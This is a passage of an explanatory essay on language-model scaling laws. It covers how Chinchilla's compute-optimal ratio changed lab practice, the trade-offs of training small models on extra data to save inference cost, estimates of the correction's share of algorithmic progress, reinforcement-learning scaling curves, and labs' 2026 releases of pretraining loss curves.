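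The influence of GPT-3 can't be completely separated from that of the scaling paper, which was part of the reason GPT-3 was so large and trained on so little text for its size. Any lab that copied those proportions was following the paper indirectly. But if OpenAI had published GPT-3 and kept the equations private, Jurassic-1 and OPT would probably have looked much the same. If it had published only the equations, so many organizations probably wouldn't have built models of this size by the end of 2021, because the equations predicted a lower loss but only GPT-3 showed that a lower loss was useful.

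### What labs took from DeepMind's correction

The influence of the 2022 Chinchilla paper is easier to trace. DeepMind never released the model, and later teams wrote about the paper's rule for balancing model size and training data.

In their LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues at Meta adopted the Chinchilla paper's finding that the best model for a given compute budget is a smaller one trained on more text. Their largest model is close to Chinchilla in both size and amount of training data. Their 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters.

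Cerebras trained seven models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter, "following DeepMind Chinchilla scaling rules". It fitted its own loss curve to the results but did not search for a better ratio. Such a search would have been expensive for a company its size. If DeepMind trained ten models at each of the nine budgets in its fixed-budget experiments, those runs alone took about 5 × 10^22 operations, two and a half times the compute used to train the largest Cerebras-GPT model.

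DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, did not take the rule on trust. Its researchers complained that the conflicting results of earlier papers "casts a dark cloud over scaling LLMs", and they fitted the curves again. They used DeepMind's fixed-budget method, with eight budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 operations and about ten splits at each. They also measured a model's size by the compute it needs for each token instead of by its parameters. The best split turned out to depend on the text:

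| Training text | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's early collection | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| DeepSeek's later, cleaner collection | 0.52 | 3.3 times |
| OpenWebText2, a small public collection | 0.58 | 3.8 times |

DeepSeek concluded that a lab with better training text should put more of its extra compute into model size. This isn't settled, because Porian and colleagues got similar exponents from their two text collections. If DeepSeek is right, a lab can use DeepMind's method but should be careful about reusing its numerical result.

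Google's language-model team also changed its approach after training PaLM on 1.4 tokens per parameter. Its May 2023 report on PaLM 2 described new experiments in which the best model size and amount of data grew at about the same rate, as DeepMind had found. The largest PaLM 2 model was much smaller than PaLM but took more compute to train.

### Why labs go past 20 tokens per parameter

DeepMind's rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a lab that sells access to a model also pays every time someone uses it. Touvron and colleagues objected that DeepMind's aim "disregards the inference budget", meaning the budget for using a model after training.

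Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and using the model takes about 2 × N for each token that it reads or writes. If people put T tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

A smaller model lowers the second term for good, at the price of a longer training run.

According to the corrected formula, a model with 15 billion parameters and 305 billion training tokens would have had the same loss as the smallest LLaMA. Meta used 43 percent more training compute than that model would have needed, an extra 1.2 × 10^22 operations. But running the smallest LLaMA takes 13 billion operations per token instead of 31 billion, which makes up for the extra training compute after about 700 billion tokens. A hundred million people using 1,000 tokens a day each would use that many in a week.

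Small models also fit on cheaper chips and answer faster, which DeepMind's rule doesn't account for. Touvron and colleagues found that their smallest model was still improving after a trillion tokens. Under DeepMind's rule, its training would have ended at about 130 billion.

Labs have since trained models on far more data per parameter. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. For the version with 8 billion parameters, that is about 4,400 tokens per parameter, or 220 times DeepMind's ratio. The formula implies that this took ten times the minimum compute needed for an equally good model, but it was fitted to runs with far lower ratios.

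A lab may choose a high ratio of tokens to parameters because it estimates that ratio to be compute-optimal, rather than to save on later use. Before training the largest Llama 3.1, Meta fitted its own allocation rule to runs of up to 10^22 operations and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25. The rule gave 402 billion parameters and 16.6 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, and Meta built almost exactly that model. For Meta's text and training methods, the compute-optimal ratio at this scale was apparently double DeepMind's.

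The ratio of training tokens to parameters is also harder to define for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 per parameter if all the parameters are counted, or 400 if only the 37 billion are.

### How much was the correction worth?

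Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that switching from OpenAI's scaling rule to DeepMind's cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM. They stopped at PaLM because GPT-4's planners probably knew of DeepMind's rule.

To judge the size of the correction, Ho and colleagues compared it with all improvements in training methods. From more than 200 language models, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8.4 months since 2012. At that rate, a factor of 4 equals nearly a year and a half of ordinary progress. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total improvement of about 22,000 times, though they warn that they never observed this directly. Measured in doublings, the correction accounts for 6 to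 14 percent of that total.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar share with a different method. They tested individual improvements on small models and extrapolated the results to 2023 levels of compute. They could account for a 3,360-fold improvement since 2012, most of it from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The correction contributed a factor of 3.7, or about 16 percent of the doublings. The total is very uncertain. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25 percent larger or smaller, the total would be between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, and the correction's share would be between 12 and 21 percent.

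The two teams calculated the saving differently. Ho's group compared the lowest loss predicted by OpenAI's formula with the lowest predicted by DeepMind's, although the two labs had measured loss on different text. Gundlach's group assumed DeepMind's formula was correct and calculated the loss a lab would get if it split its compute according to OpenAI's rule. This comparison is cleaner, but it used DeepMind's faulty published constants. The next table shows the same calculation with Epoch AI's corrected constants.

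| Training compute | Saving over the 2020 rule, published constants | Saving over the 2020 rule, corrected constants | Saving over the model as trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^22 (the 2023 figure used by Gundlach's group) | 3.7 times | 2.4 times | |
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 11 times | 5.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.5 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 26 times | 10 times | 1.7 times |

At the 2023 figure, the corrected constants reduce the correction's share from 16 to about 11 percent. The savings over the rule grow quickly with compute because the two exponents differ, which widens the gap between the recommended model sizes. On the fitted line in OpenAI's paper, the optimal model for PaLM's compute budget had 2.3 trillion parameters and trained on only 180 billion tokens. Neither Google nor anyone else built that model, so the last column better shows what the correction saved in practice, which was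 a factor of about 1.5 to 3 for the oversized models of 2020 to 2022.

Gundlach and colleagues write that their estimate "does not provide causal evidence", because for many models nobody knows what recipe the developers used.

Another reason not to count the whole factor as progress is that Megatron-LM already had good proportions in 2019, so part of the gain in 2022 only recovered what the field had lost. The five models in the table above by labs that followed GPT-3 (Jurassic-1, Yuan 1.0, Megatron-Turing NLG, OPT and BLOOM) took about 2.1 × 10^24 operations in total. By the formula, well-proportioned models could have reached the same losses with half of that. The wasted half is nearly twice the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

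### Could labs have managed without the papers?

Publication mattered most to organizations that could afford one large training run but not the experiments needed to plan it. Cerebras took its ratio of training data to parameters from the published work. BigScience got a method and a reason to think that a single expensive run would work. The papers also helped managers ask for money, since they could show funders a straight line that predicted the next model's performance. Even Google changed this ratio in its models after March 2022, although it had more computing power than almost anyone and its sister lab, DeepMind, had known the better ratio for months.

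The organizations that spent the most did not need the papers to start. Microsoft put a billion dollars into OpenAI in July 2019, six months before OpenAI published its scaling laws. OpenAI planned GPT-3 from its own unpublished results, and Anthropic's founders took that expertise with them when they left OpenAI. A lab without such people could fit the curves itself. DeepSeek's search for the best split of compute between model size and training data took at most 2.4 × 10^22 operations, assuming every run used the largest compute budget. That is 3 percent of the compute for its 67-billion-parameter model. If the best split depends on the training text, any careful lab has to do this work whatever others have published.

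Refitting is inexpensive, so labs may have had little need of the published numbers by 2024, but that does not show they would have found the correction on their own in 2021. DeepSeek knew what to test because two published papers disagreed, and it took the fixed-budget method from one of them. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI could all have run the correct experiment in the 26 months between the two papers. There is no public sign that any of them did, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Google committed to very large runs with the wrong proportions. The 2022 paper therefore probably brought the correction forward by a year or more for most of the industry, though another lab would have found it eventually.

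"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) convinced researchers that loss would keep falling predictably with scale, which was true and valuable, but gave them a wrong rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The rule did more harm than it would have in an unpublished memo, because other labs could cite it or copy the model built on it. Publication also let Hoffmann and colleagues examine OpenAI's method and correct the rule, and later explanations of the error rely on details in the paper.

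### What labs have disclosed since 2023

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 set the pattern for the leading companies. OpenAI promoted its accurate forecast of the model's loss as "predictable scaling", but it withheld the fitted constants and plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that the method worked but couldn't use it themselves. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. Companies that give away their models have been more open. Meta and DeepSeek published their exponents, and Meta also published the prediction it used to size Llama 3.1.

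Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, has followed a similar course. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising steadily with the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning, but left the numbers off the compute axis. The most detailed public study came a year later from researchers at Meta and several universities. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU hours and fitted

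success rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where R is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute, M is the compute at which the model is halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the climb is. This is an S-shaped curve instead of a power law, since a success rate can't go above 100 percent. From the early part of a run of 100,000 GPU hours, they predicted the rest closely. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only got the model there sooner.

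A scaling law for reinforcement learning matters more than it used to, because loss after pretraining (the initial training on text) now explains less of what a finished model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

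In late 2026 two leading companies released figures they had long kept private. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed that labs agree on limits to pretraining loss and not go past each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the release rare transparency from a closed lab.

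Anthropic answered on December 4, when Kaplan (2026) released the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarking that "Labs rarely share this kind of data". Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that labs would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect pretraining loss. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic makes a rare release of its loss curve, revealing three generations of powerful internal models") that the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026.

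These releases show how fast the labs are moving, but they are not scaling laws, because both companies plotted loss against time rather than against compute, parameters or tokens. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. More compute, better text or a better training method could each produce such a sharp bend in OpenAI's curve, and a rival can't tell from the dates alone which of them to copy.

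Sam McCandlish, who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心. This is an upper limit for a group of models, so it doesn't give the training compute for any point on Anthropic's curve.
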